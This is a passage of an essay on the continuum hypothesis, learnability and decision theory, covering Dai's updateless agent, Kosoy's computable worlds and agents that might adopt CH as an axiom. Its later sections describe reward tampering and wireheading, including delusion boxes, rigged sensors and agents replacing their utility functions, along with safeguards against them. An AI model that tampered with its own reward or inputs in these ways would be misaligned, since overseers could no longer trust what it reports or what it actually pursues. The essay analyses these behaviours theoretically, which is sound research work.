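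An actual opponent couldn't show anyone a point with endless random digits. Hart notes that if the points are rational numbers, Alice and Bob have a simple strategy, because one can list the rational numbers and treat them like whole numbers. He leaves open whether the resulting learner is useful. If the points are decimals with at most 100 digits, the learner can name all of them without a sample, which amounts to an advertisement for everybody.

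The computable numbers in the interval, whose digits a program can print one after another, include all its rational numbers but not all its points. There are only countably many, so ZFC proves that a learner exists for them. But no program can list them, and Taylor concludes that no algorithm could learn in this case either. So a solution can be unusable even when ZFC proves that it exists.

In a newer result, an agent that can choose at random doesn't need the function whose existence is in doubt. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) studies learners that see only examples to which an unknown rule applies. In its main example there is a large set A and an endless list of extra points called markers. A rule applies either to a single point or to all of A and one marker. A learner that has seen several points of A must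 choose a marker, which may be the wrong one. If it picks one of the first 100 markers at random, each has only a 1% chance of being included by mistake. A learner that can't choose at random has to let the sample determine the marker, and when A has size ℵ<sub>ω</sub>, ZFC doesn't settle whether there is a good way to do so.

### Ranking endless futures

A ranking of possible futures is also a set, and Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, asks whether a fair one exists. He represents a future as an endless stream of numbers between 0 and 1, one for the welfare of each generation. He calls a ranking ethical if it meets these conditions:

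- Of any two streams, either one is better or they are equally good, and the comparisons are transitive.
- Exchanging the welfare of any two generations leaves a stream equally good.
- If every generation is better off in one stream than in another, the first stream is better.

Comparing totals doesn't work, because they are usually infinite. One could prefer the stream whose running total eventually stays ahead, but sometimes neither does. Let *u* repeat 1, 0, 0, 1 forever and let *v* repeat 0, 1, 1, 0. Then *u* is ahead after one generation, they are tied after two, *v* is ahead after three, they are tied after four, and the cycle repeats. Calling such pairs equally good leads to a contradiction. If we raise the first generation of *v* from 0 to ½, the new stream is always ahead of *v* and so is better. But neither the new stream nor *u* stays ahead of the other, so *u* would be exactly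 as good as both *v* and the new stream.

In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson used the full axiom of choice to prove that an ethical ranking exists, so its existence is provable in ZFC. His proof starts from the comparisons that fairness and improvement settle and uses the axiom to fill in the rest consistently. Zame showed that the existence of an ethical ranking is independent of a weaker theory, ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) together with the axiom of dependent choice. This axiom allows an endless sequence of choices, each of which can depend on the one before. Zame says that almost all of formal economics and all of classical analysis need no more than this weaker theory.

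His proof shows that no ethical ranking is measurable. Suppose one were, and that two streams are generated by choosing every generation's welfare at random. Exchanging generations doesn't affect which stream is better, so by a standard theorem the chance that the first is better is 0 or 1. The second is equally likely to be better, so both chances must be 0, and almost all streams would be equally good.

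A random stream has about a 65% chance of giving the first generation at most 0.8, the second at most 0.9, the third at most 0.95, and so on. Adding 0.1 to the first generation, 0.05 to the second, 0.025 to the third, and so on makes each of these streams better, because every generation gains. The new streams also have a total chance of 65%. So 65% of streams would be among the equally good ones and another 65% would be better than those, which is impossible.

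Solovay's model satisfies ZF and dependent choice, but every set of real numbers in it is measurable, so it contains no ethical ranking. (Solovay's construction assumes that a large cardinal axiom is consistent with ZFC.) Zame also proved that no ranking defined in the language of set theory can be proved ethical in ZFC.

### Does it matter that nobody can use them?

Hart's reply also applies to Zame's rankings, since every computable ranking is measurable. Someone comparing two futures one generation at a time could never safely stop. Suppose the first thousand generations each have 0.9 in the first future and 0.1 in the second, while all later generations have 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Every ethical ranking puts the second future ahead, because exchanging the second future's first thousand generations with its next thousand leaves every generation better off than in the first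 future.

If an agent only compares streams that eventually repeat, it doesn't need the axiom of choice. It can prefer the stream with the higher average over a cycle. If the averages are equal, the difference between the running totals also eventually repeats, and the agent can prefer the stream whose running total is higher on average over a cycle. This rule is complete and transitive, treats generations equally and respects improvements. It ranks *u* and *v* as equally good and the improved version of *v* above both.

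The reply does not apply to one kind of goal. A philosopher might hold that any two futures compare as better, worse or equally good, with no favour to earlier generations, even if nobody can ever find out how. This view requires only that such a ranking exist. None exists in Solovay's model, so the view would be false there, and whether the philosopher is right about ethics depends on a question about sets.

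Unlike the axiom of choice alone, V = L would let this philosopher define a particular ranking and prove that it is ethical, because V = L gives a definable order for making all the choices in Svensson's proof. But applying the definition could take uncountably many steps, so the definition wouldn't help anyone choose between two policies.

For an agent that has to carry out a procedure, a counterexample to the reply would be a task on which some program succeeds if CH is true and fails if it is false. No such task exists if the inputs are finite, because whether a program succeeds on every finite input is an arithmetical question, and the constructions of Gödel and Cohen don't change the answers to arithmetical questions.

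Independent sentences of arithmetic can arise even when learners must be computable. Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, quotes an earlier claim that requiring computability would rule out independence results of Ben-David's type, which seems right for results that depend on the size of the continuum. But Sterkenburg shows that if ZFC proves no false arithmetical sentences, there are infinitely many learning tasks for which it can't settle whether a computable learner exists. No program can decide this question for every task, but if ZFC settled every case, a program could do so by searching for proofs.

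In one such task, an agent sees labelled examples and must identify a finite set of whole numbers. The largest number in the set must be a step at which a machine searching for a contradiction in ZFC is still running. If the machine ever halts, there are only finitely many possible sets, and enough examples will lead to a good guess. If it never halts, every finite set is possible, and no fixed number of examples is enough. The agent therefore has a stake in whether ZFC is consistent, but if it will only ever meet numbers below a million, it can find out all it needs by running the machine for a million steps.

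The other way to get a counterexample would be to find a physical process that does what no program can. Li imagines a lamp connected to a spinner, and the hypothesis that the lamp lights exactly when the pointer stops in a certain nonmeasurable set. Nobody could use this hypothesis to predict anything, because nobody could tell whether a given position is in the set. Any record of the lamp's behaviour would also fit a measurable set, such as the set of recorded positions at which it lit.

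Taylor imagines a machine that can tell which of any two points comes later in an order like Alice and Bob's. The machine would make the learner easy to build, and Taylor remarks that it would allow an experiment on CH. An agent with such a learner could win the prize for naming most of the opponent's 1,000 points. But it would have to keep naming points that the opponent had picked at random and never shown it, and anyone watching would more likely suspect that the opponent's choices weren't random.

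## Wei Dai's agent with preferences over all of mathematics

The website owner and the moral philosopher had a stake in set theory only because something else they wanted depended on it. An agent could also value mathematical facts directly. The computer engineer Wei Dai made the most explicit proposal for such an agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Such an agent can influence the mathematical facts that depend on its decisions, but CH isn't one of them.

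### Choosing the output of a program

Dai treats the agent as a program, S. S has access to its own source code, receives a string X containing its memories and sensory input, and must return a string Y. It chooses its output by working out what would follow from returning Y on input X instead of some other string Z. If S returns Y, every program that runs S on X as one of its steps receives Y, as does every program that instead runs S′, a differently written program that always gives the same answers as S. Dai treats the physical world as one more program that runs S, so preferences about the world become preferences about how programs run.

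The designer gives S a list of programs and a utility function over the ways they could all run. For each possible output, S estimates how likely each of these ways is, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. The idea became known as updateless decision theory because S doesn't use its observations to remove programs from the list.

In one of Dai's examples, an agent with $100 faces a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, someone asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, the agent receives $10,000, but only if a predictor has worked out that it would have paid on heads. After seeing heads, an agent that considers only that case keeps its money, but Dai's agent counts both cases. If the predictor is perfect, paying leaves the agent with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. Even with a poor predictor,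 paying is better if it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

S can settle mathematical facts in the same way. Let P be a program that runs S on a certain input and prints 1 if S returns "yes" and 0 if it returns "no". P takes no input, so "P prints 1" is a sentence of arithmetic with a fixed truth value, and ZFC proves or refutes it. S can't change that value from false to true, but the value depends on how S decides. *Controlling Constant Programs* discusses this kind of control, and the wiki entry *ambient decision theory* describes a variant of Dai's theory built around it.

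If S in fact returns "yes", then "S returns 'no'" is a mathematical falsehood, and anything follows from a falsehood. So S can't deduce what would happen if it returned "no". Dai gives S a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that estimates such consequences, and says that handling this kind of uncertainty is an open problem. Without a sensible subroutine, it is unclear which facts depend on S.

### Bending a mathematical object

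Some facts that depend on S are far from trivial. The universal prior gives every finite bit string a probability, roughly the chance that a computer running a random program will print it. *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory) suggests choosing a string that describes a paperclip and asking the agent to maximize that string's probability. Some of the programs simulate our world, where S runs, so the agent could raise the probability by covering the world with paperclips. The post warns readers not to try this, even with a nicer string.

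The agent in this example has a truth goal about a purely mathematical object. It has to do something in the world to achieve the goal, because changing its own beliefs wouldn't achieve it.

*ambient control of the arithmetical hierarchy* goes further, using the example of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts. S is one of those programs, so whether S halts affects the digits of the constant. Anyone who knew all the digits could work out which programs halt, and could then ask harder questions about programs that consult this information, and so on. The post raises the possibility that S therefore controls sentences of arithmetic at every level of complexity, but describes this as confusing.

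### Preferences over the sentences of set theory

Dai's third example extends the agent's preferences to everything in mathematics. It starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. (Hamkins's multiverse, by contrast, contains only universes of sets.) The designer could represent the agent's preferences by a utility function over conjunctions of sentences in a formal set theory. The agent then "optimizes" the parts of mathematics that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason or have intuitions about. Dai proposes this as the default for a general decision theory. He argues that we can't rule out that Tegmark is right, or that we care about mathematical structures directly, whether or not they exist physically.

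A utility function of this kind can mention CH, but CH doesn't depend on the agent's decisions. The agent's output is an arithmetical fact, and arithmetical facts don't settle CH. So the agent should give CH the same probability, *p*, whatever it outputs.

Whether *p* matters depends on how the utility function combines CH with other things. Suppose the agent can run program A or program B.

| Utility function | Run A, CH true | Run A, CH false | Run B, CH true | Run B, CH false | Better choice |
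|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH is worth 100 in itself | 106 | 6 | 104 | 4 | A, whatever *p* is |
| A's worth depends on CH | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | A if *p* is above 0.4 |

With the first utility function, CH adds the same amount to both options, so it doesn't affect the choice, as on the universe view. The second resembles the goal of the set theorist who cared only about true theorems, so the agent needs a value for *p*.

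Dai's agent could honestly say in both cases that it cares whether CH is true, but nothing would follow from its answer in the first case.

The agent's choice can, however, affect whether certain sentences are independent of ZFC. Let D be the sentence "CH is true or P prints 1". If the agent returns "yes", P prints 1, and the steps of its run give a ZFC proof of D. If the agent returns "no", D is true exactly when CH is, so ZFC can't settle it (if ZFC is consistent). An agent that wants D to be true should return "yes", which also achieves the proof goal for D without changing the agent's axioms.

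Dai's list of *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* led to a discussion of where a probability for CH might come from. One reply, apparently Dai's own, agrees with Kreisel that second-order logic gives CH a definite truth value, and compares CH with P = NP, the unproved claim that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Even if no accepted theory settles P = NP, an agent still has to decide whether to look for a fast method, and the reply suggests that the same principles might cover decisions that involve CH. But the two differ in that P = NP is a sentence of arithmetic whose truth value affects which programs work, while the truth value of CH has no such effect.

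### Mathematics that no single language can express

Dai later raised a difficulty for his own proposal. Alfred Tarski proved that no language that can express arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. The language of set theory therefore cannot define "true sentence of set theory". If it could, self-reference of the kind Gödel used would produce a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true.

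For example, an agent could have a list of all the sentences of set theory and value the first at ½ if it is true, the second at ¼, the third at ⅛ and so on. Each sentence is easy to state, but set theory can't define the total value, a number between 0 and 1, because the total's binary digits would show which sentences are true. A richer language can define the total, but it can't define truth for its own sentences either. Dai thinks that each part of mathematics he cares about may be expressible in some formal theory, but that no single theory can express them all. Any utility function written for him will therefore leave something out.

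Dai (2005) had met the same problem in connection with evidence. *is induction unformalizable?* imagines aliens who sell boxes that can tell whether any given program halts. Scientists test a sample box and find nothing wrong with it, but a reasoner that considers only computable hypotheses can't take the aliens' claim seriously. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* points out that a stronger language for stating hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, since the aliens could offer a box that recognises the truths of that language. The reasoner would give their claim probability zero, although a sensible person would give it some small chance.

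Dai (2009) returned to the question in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. Yudkowsky replied that the universal prior doesn't assume a computable universe and is meant to predict as well as any computable reasoner, including one that thinks about uncomputable things. That is a good answer about prediction, but it doesn't help with values, because an agent could predict everything the aliens' box will do and still be unable to state its goal if the goal concerns truth in its own language.

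*Consistent extrapolated beliefs about math?* (2014) resists a similar conclusion about beliefs. Its author is suspicious of the idea that no formal theory could cover everything one believes about the integers, because it resembles the claim that human minds are uncomputable. If some process could work out all these beliefs in advance, it would amount to a program that prints sentences, and so to a formal theory. By Gödel's second theorem, that theory can't be consistent and prove its own consistency. The author therefore suggests believing that all one's beliefs about the integers follow from some theory one doesn't yet know, and giving up the belief that they are consistent.

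This may be right about beliefs, but people can care about sentences that their theory leaves open, so a theory that covers all of someone's beliefs needn't settle everything they care about. In any case, Tarski's theorem is a problem for an agent that tries to care about all of mathematics at once, but not for one that cares only about CH, because the language of set theory can state CH.

### Caring without existence

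An agent with preferences over every structure also has to decide how much weight to give each one. According to the essay *PSA*, some people look for an objective measure of how real each world is, while others, including Dai, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, have suggested that the weights express how much we care about each world.

Garrabrant, a mathematician, explained his version in 2014 with an imaginary conversation about creatures that evolve in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The people simulating the creatures stop the simulation just before a crisis that could kill them all. One speaker still hopes the creatures survive, meaning that the rule would lead to their survival if anyone kept applying it. This speaker would care less about the creatures if the rule took millions of bits to state, and thinks the question of which worlds really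 exist is meaningless.

Garrabrant's weighting counts a world about a million times as much (2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576) as one whose description is 20 bits longer. For example, one world might be like ours, and another might be the same until tomorrow, when the rain turns to acid, and take 20 more bits to describe. An agent with these weights will prepare for acid rain only if the preparation does about a million times more good in the second world than harm in the first. The weights act as probabilities, since someone who thought the second world a million times less likely would make the same choice.

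An agent of this kind has no use for a fact about which of the structures that satisfy ZFC is the real universe of sets. If asked whether it cares if CH is true, it can say only how much it cares about the structures in which CH holds and how much about those in which CH fails. Simplicity gives it little guidance, because "ZFC and CH" and "ZFC and not CH" are almost equally short. Its decisions affect neither kind of structure, except through the few facts that depend on its own output.

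An agent whose weights express its own concerns can't get whatever it wants just by caring differently. One reader asked Garrabrant why he didn't walk into a casino and care really hard about winning. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays $500, and the worlds in which it wins have a thousandth of the agent's weight. The ticket is then worth 50 cents. If the agent stopped caring about the worlds in which it loses, the ticket would seem to be worth $500. But the agent has to decide whether to make this change using its old weights, and by those it would lose 50 cents on average. Garrabrant gave a similar answer, saying that he could perhaps reprogram himself but didn't want to, because it wouldn't help the worlds he cares about now. By its old weights, an agent would also gain nothing from moving all its concern to structures in which CH holds.

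The weights are harder to defend. *PSA* sees no good reason for probabilities to depend entirely on preferences. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* accepts that how much to help each version of oneself is a personal judgement, but rejects the preference for simple worlds as unappealing and paradoxical. The length of a description also depends on the language, and someone who wanted to favour CH could choose a language in which "ZFC and CH" is a single symbol. *PSA* would rather drop the weights and add up everything that matters across all worlds, using an arithmetic in which infinity plus one is more than infinity. It concedes that the total may depend on the order of addition, which is also why no one could say what share of Hamkins's universes satisfy CH.

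Agents with different weights can still understand one another. *i like simplicity but not that much* compares agents that care about worlds to different degrees with theories that have the same sentences but different axioms. One agent may care mostly about structures in which CH holds and another about those in which it fails, yet both can mean the same thing by "CH".

### Leaving out uncomputable worlds

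Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, proposed a much smaller collection of worlds. She represents each world as an infinite sequence of bits and weights the sequences by the universal prior, so that only what programs can generate counts. She reasons that the agent is itself a program and receives only finitely many bits in any finite time. The agent may use uncomputable objects as models, but she sees no need to suppose that they exist at the basic level and regards them as imaginary products of manipulating symbols.

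She supported this with a claim about evidence. Suppose a program reads a sequence bit by bit and keeps reporting a probability that it is one particular sequence, *x*. If the reports approach 1 for *x* and 0 for every other sequence, then *x* is computable, so evidence of this kind can never single out an uncomputable world. After some stage, the reports for *x* stay above ½, while every other sequence eventually gets one below ½. One can therefore find the first bit of *x* by running the program on all possible beginnings until this rules out every sequence that starts with 0 or every sequence that starts with 1. The later bits follow in the same way.

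Dai wasn't persuaded. Suppose that one of the aliens' boxes always answers within a fixed time, never contradicts ZFC, and also gives reasonable answers to questions ZFC can't settle. He thought that more and more tests would rule out every simple theory the box might be running, making it increasingly likely that the box really recognises halting programs. Kosoy answered that one could never be sure that some unknown stronger theory wasn't producing the answers. Her argument is stronger if only predictions matter, since any finite record of answers also fits a computable box. But Dai also worried about building her assumption into a powerful AI that might be unable to reason its way out of it.

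Kosoy also restricts which goals an agent may have. If a series of histories agrees with some history for longer and longer, and each is worth at least a certain amount, that history must be worth at least that amount too. This rules out the goal of the agent that waited in a room for 100 coins. Histories in which the machine halts at step 10, 1,000, 1,000,000 and so on are each worth 100, and they agree for longer and longer with the history in which it never halts, which is worth 0. Agents with permitted goals rarely need to know what happens in the unlimited long run. Kosoy told Dai that such an AI wouldn't have to know whether a fast method for the P = NP problems exists, only whether it could find one soon enough to make the search worthwhile.

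Kosoy's worlds don't include whether CH is true, because programs print the same bits either way. Her agent could care about how many proofs mathematicians write about CH, but not about whether CH is true. If there is a fact about CH, and the people who built the agent cared about it, the agent would have lost one of their values. Kosoy accepted that some loss seems inevitable when an AI with fixed formal assumptions takes over from informal human reasoning, and said she didn't know how to solve this.

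## An agent that adds the sentence it cares about to its own axioms

Kosoy's agent has to work with the formal assumptions its designers gave it. Other agents might be able to edit their own axioms. If such an agent cares about CH, it can add CH to its axioms. Whether this is worth any effort depends on whether the agent has a truth goal, a proof goal or a verdict goal.

### A day's work

Suppose the agent reasons from ZFC, gives CH a probability of 0.5, and has one day. It can spend the day either sorting a library's post, which has a value of 0.1 to it, or rewriting itself to add CH to its axioms. In the evening, its goal about CH contributes a value of 1 or 0. The table gives the expected value that the agent calculates in the morning for each option.

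| Goal | Sort the post | Adopt CH |
|---|---|---|
| Truth goal: CH is true | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Proof goal: ZFC proves CH | 0.1 | 0 |
| Verdict goal: the axioms held in the evening prove CH | 0.1 | 1 |

The agent thinks there is an even chance that CH is true, and nothing it does during the day affects whether it is. The truth goal therefore contributes 0.5 to both options, and sorting the post adds 0.1. If the agent gave CH a probability of 0.9, sorting the post would be worth 1 and adopting CH 0.9, so adopting CH would still be worth 0.1 less.

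With the proof goal, CH contributes nothing, because ZFC doesn't prove CH and adding an axiom to the agent's list doesn't change what ZFC proves. The 0 is slightly too low, since an inconsistent ZFC would prove everything, including CH. If the agent assigns a probability of one in a thousand to ZFC being inconsistent, the values are 0.101 and 0.001.

With the verdict goal, an agent that sorts the post still has only the axioms of ZFC in the evening. Its evaluation finds no proof of CH, so it gets only the 0.1 for sorting. If it adopts CH as an axiom instead, the evaluation finds a one-line proof and the agent gets 1. It would prefer to sort the post only if that were worth more than 1.

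An agent with a truth goal can also go wrong if it compares its options using the wrong beliefs. After adopting CH, it is certain of CH and rates its situation at 1. If in the morning it chose whichever option it would rate higher in the evening, it would compare 0.6 for leaving its axioms alone with 1 for adopting CH, and it would adopt CH. So the agent needs a goal about the right thing and must also judge its options by beliefs that the options don't change.

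### Delusion boxes

Agents can also cheat by altering what they see. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent change its own inputs. All inputs from the world pass through the box, which runs a program the agent chooses. At first the program leaves them unchanged.

Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would reprogram the box. An agent that maximises reward makes the box always report the highest reward. If honest work earns an average reward of *r* out of 1, the agent does this once it is more than 1/(2 − *r*) sure that the box exists, if not sooner. That threshold is two thirds when *r* is ½. An agent whose goal is to see certain observations makes the box produce them. An agent that wants to predict its inputs makes the box produce something monotonous. But an agent that wants to learn as much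 as possible about its environment doesn't keep using the box, because it learns nothing from made-up inputs.

An agent with a verdict goal is most like one that wants to see certain observations, since a particular output satisfies either agent, however it is produced. Hibbard (2013) notes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the delusion box is a precise analogue of the original wireheading experiment on rats only for agents with a reward signal. The output of the evaluation gives an agent with a verdict goal something like that signal, but an agent with a truth goal about CH has no such signal to increase.

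But adopting CH changes only the agent's reasoning, while the box changes only what an agent sees, so a model of agents that change themselves is a closer match for adoption.

### Judging by present or future values

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future. The paper calls an agent hedonistic if it judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, and proves that installing the function that always returns 1 is optimal for such an agent.

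Everitt and colleagues call an agent realistic if it judges the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts how a change would affect its later behaviour. The realistic chess agent doesn't type the command that would install a new utility function, because its future self would no longer try to win. Everitt and colleagues reserve the word "wireheading" for tampering with evidence or reward that comes from outside the agent, but installing the new function is still wireheading in the wider sense.

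We can apply this to CH by treating the list of axioms as part of the verdict goal's utility function. With only ZFC on the list, the function returns 0 for CH. With CH on the list, it returns 1 whatever happens in the world, so adopting CH is equivalent to the chess agent's command. A hedonistic agent adopts CH. A realistic agent judges both options by the function it has in the morning, which gives 0 for CH either way, so it sorts the post.

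A designer could also treat the list as part of the state that the utility function evaluates, like the position on a chessboard. The function would then assign 1 if the list proves CH in the evening, and adopting CH would not change the function. A realistic agent would adopt CH, because its present function assigns 1 to the result. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar gap in their result. They show that a realistic chess agent won't replace its utility function, but it might still tamper with the chess program to get reward without winning. Judging by present values therefore helps only if the present goal is about the right thing, such as the sets themselves or provability from a fixed list.

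Everitt and colleagues also describe ignorant agents, which judge a change by their present values but don't foresee that it will affect how they act. Their agents change goals or policies, but the same distinctions apply to an agent that changes its beliefs. The set theorist from earlier could prove either 10 theorems that assume CH, worth 6 by her present beliefs, or 20 that assume its negation, worth 8. If she adopts CH, she will choose the 10.

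| How she judges the change | Value of adopting CH | Value of leaving her axioms alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the beliefs she will have afterwards | 10 | 8 | Adopts CH |
| By present beliefs, assuming she will still prove the 20 | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| By present beliefs, foreseeing that she will prove the 10 | 6 | 8 | Leaves them alone |

An indifferent agent, as in the middle row, may make a harmful change by accident. Earlier work had not ruled this out. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves only that an agent won't change its utility function if it requires a strict gain before making any change. Everitt and colleagues show that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes however it breaks ties.

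### What a Gödel machine would have to prove

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a stricter rule for programs that rewrite themselves in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine starts with axioms about its hardware, its own initial program, its environment and its utility function, and it searches for proofs while it works. It may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that making the change now has a higher utility than carrying on. Since carrying on includes looking for a better change, the proof also shows that making this change now has a higher utility than waiting for another.

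The machine may change its axioms too. Schmidhuber's example is a machine that adds theorems it could already derive, to avoid deriving them again. CH isn't such a theorem, so the machine would have to prove that adding CH is useful by its present utility function. With the truth goal, it can instead prove that sorting the post is better than adopting CH, without using any probabilities. If CH is true, sorting the post gives 1.1 and adopting CH gives 1. If CH is false, they give 0.1 and 0.

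With the verdict goal, the machine can prove that adopting CH is worth it. Its list of axioms will then contain CH, so the evaluation will return "true". The machine also has to prove that the evaluation wouldn't return "true" if it sorted the post instead. If the evaluation only looks for proofs up to a certain length, the machine can in principle do this by checking them all. It then adopts CH. Requiring a proof prevents mistakes in pursuing a goal but doesn't correct the goal itself. Ring and Orseau likewise remark that a Gödel machine would still use the delusion box.

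The machine might also be able to adopt CH under a relaxed version of the rule. Schmidhuber allows a version in which the machine may make any change that it can prove won't make things worse. Suppose that adopting CH uses no resources and that the machine's goals are only about computations. ZFC can prove that adding CH yields no new theorems about whole numbers, so the machine might be able to prove that the change is harmless and adopt CH. For the same reason it might adopt the negation of CH, so its choice could have nothing to do with whether CH is true.

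### An alteration that nothing exposes

A falsified sensor leaves traces that other instruments can detect. If a chess agent rigs its sensor to report a win, its pieces still disappear from the board. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of mismatch to prevent tampering. Their agent has beliefs about the reward it will observe, and separate beliefs about the reward its true utility function, which it doesn't fully know, would give.

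Suppose there are three possible rewards and the agent knows nothing about how good a certain position is. It assigns probability ⅓ to the true function giving that position the highest reward. But if it has rigged the sensor, it expects to observe the highest reward with probability 1. Everitt and Hutter forbid any action that could lead to such a mismatch.

So the agent cannot expect any permitted action to shift its beliefs about its true utility function. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change someone's belief about whether there is milk in it, but seeing the milk should. Deluding oneself is like deciding to look while holding up a picture of milk.

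The same test works for an agent's credence in CH, the probability it gives to CH. An honest investigation might have an even chance of raising that credence from 0.5 to 0.8 and an even chance of lowering it to 0.2, so the expected credence is still 0.5. An agent that plans to adopt CH as an axiom knows that its credence will become 1, whatever the truth about sets. The plan therefore fails the test before the agent carries it out. The test is needed because adopting CH may never have bad consequences.

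| What the agent does | What it gets wrong | Can experience show the mistake? | Can it cost the agent something else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes a sensor at the highest reward | The state of the world | Yes, through other sensors | Yes |
| Adopts "ZFC is inconsistent" | Whether a machine ever halts | Not by any given step | Yes, if it waits for the machine |
| Adopts CH | At most, a fact about infinite sets | No | Only if another goal depends on CH |

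The last two rows assume that ZFC is consistent, and the last also relies on the fact that adding CH to ZFC yields no new predictions about machines.

### What is wrong with adopting CH?

Adding the sentence to its axioms satisfies the verdict goal, so the agent gets its 1. Whether this is wireheading depends on what, if anything, the verdict was meant to track.

According to a Platonist, the verdict was meant to track whether CH is true in the one universe of sets. By adopting CH, the agent has become certain of something it had only an even chance of being right about. We can measure its error by the squared distance between its credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A credence of 0.5 has an error of 0.25 whether or not CH is true. Certainty has an error of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so adopting CH doubles the expected error to 0.5. Perhaps nobody will ever detect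 the error, but an agent that wanted to be right about sets is now worse off, and it has lost 0.1 as well.

In a footnote, Everitt and Hutter compare the choice between reward and real achievement to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user pleasant delusions and make them useless to the outside world. They say a reward-maximising agent would enter the machine, but an agent with a utility function over states of the world wouldn't. For a Platonist, adopting CH as an axiom is like having a delusion about a single point. The agent can still sort post as well as before, so someone who doesn't care about sets may see no harm in it.

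On the multiverse view, there is no single fact about whether CH is true, but we can read the credence of 0.5 as uncertainty about which universe the agent's word "set" refers to. If the goal is that CH hold in some universe, sorting the post has value 1.1 and adopting CH has value 1. If the goal is that CH hold in every universe, the values are 0.1 and 0. If the goal is that CH hold in whichever universe the agent is discussing in the evening, the values are 0.6 and 1, so adopting CH is better. If the goal is that CH hold in the universe the agent was discussing in the morning, the values are 0.6 and 0.5, and the evening verdict is about the wrong universe.

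Conventionalism is the most favourable view for the agent. Suppose that accepting an axiom can make it true, and that nothing had settled whether CH was true in the agent's language. CH then has no truth value in the morning. Sorting the post leaves CH without one and is worth 0.1, while adopting CH makes it true and is worth 1, even if the agent's goal is for CH to be true.

Suppose the agent is unsure which view is right, and gives conventionalism of this kind a probability of *q* and Platonism a probability of 1 − *q*. Sorting the post is worth 0.5(1 − *q*) + 0.1, and adopting CH is worth 0.5(1 − *q*) + *q*. Adopting CH is therefore better whenever *q* is above 0.1, so even an agent that thinks Platonism is 85% likely should adopt CH.

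That conclusion is hasty, because a new axiom can change what a sentence means instead of making the original sentence true. So *q* has to be the probability that the meaning of the agent's words was unsettled and that settling it would satisfy the agent's goal. If the agent wanted CH to hold of the sets Cantor was studying, or took the goal from someone else, *q* should be much lower. The agent also gains a motive to believe conventionalism, so it needs to be as careful about its philosophy of mathematics as about CH.

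### Choosing which theorems to look at

An agent can also raise its credence in CH without accepting any unproved sentence. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows how someone who says only true things can push a reasoner's beliefs almost anywhere. The reasoner has computable probabilities and gives no theorem a probability of 0. When it sees a theorem, it rules out the cases that the theorem excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The post is about Peano arithmetic, but the argument also works for ZFC if ZFC is consistent.

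Suppose the reasoner's credence in CH is ½, and let *t* be a theorem to which it would give a probability of ½ if it supposed that CH was true. Someone shows it a proof that CH implies *t*, which holds because every sentence implies a theorem. This excludes the case in which CH is true and *t* is false, which had a probability of ¼. CH has ¼ of the remaining ¾, so the reasoner's credence in CH falls to ⅓. A second theorem of this kind lowers it to ⅕, and after ten it is 1/1,025. Someone can instead raise the credence by showing the reasoner that *c* implies CH, where *c* is a refutable sentence to which it would give a probability of ½ if it supposed that CH was false. Ten such sentences raise its credence from ½ to 1,024/1,025.

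A suitable *t* always exists. Otherwise a program could use the reasoner's probabilities to tell provable sentences from refutable ones, and no program can do that for every sentence.

The trick depends on showing the reasoner less than one knows. If the reasoner thought *t* equally likely whether or not CH was true, learning *t* itself would leave its credence in CH at ½. Learning only that CH implies *t* lowers that credence. The reasoner can't predict the bias, because by its own probabilities the credence had a ¾ chance of falling to ⅓ and a ¼ chance of rising to 1, for an average of ½. So this kind of steering passes the test that adopting CH fails.

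Demski mainly worries that mathematicians might do this to themselves. As a real example, he suggests that learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox may lower someone's belief in the axiom of choice. Gödel doubted CH for a similar reason. Someone who wanted CH to be true could look only for implausible consequences of its negation, and every theorem they found would be correct. To guard against this, they would have to look equally hard for implausible consequences of CH.

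In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski shows that a reasoner can't protect itself by predicting which theorems the manipulator will show it. The manipulator can just go through all the theorems in turn and show that the target sentence implies each of them. The reasoner's credence in that sentence will then sink to 0 unless the reasoner gives some positive probability to all the theorems being true together. No computable probabilities of the kind Demski considers can do this. He adds that the manipulator only stands for a bad search order in the reasoner's own theorem-prover, so an agent can mislead itself without anyone intending it.

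Sam Eisenstat found a partial repair, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The reasoner treats the theorems it sees as if they were sentences drawn at random, each with a fixed weight, skipping any that contradict earlier ones by simple logic. Its credence in a sentence is the probability that the sentence will eventually be drawn. If CH and its negation each have a weight of 1%, either could always be drawn next, so the credence in CH stays between 0.01 and 0.99 until a proof settles the matter. If the reasoner keeps learning theorems forever, its credence also approaches a limit that depends only on which theorems it learns, not their order.

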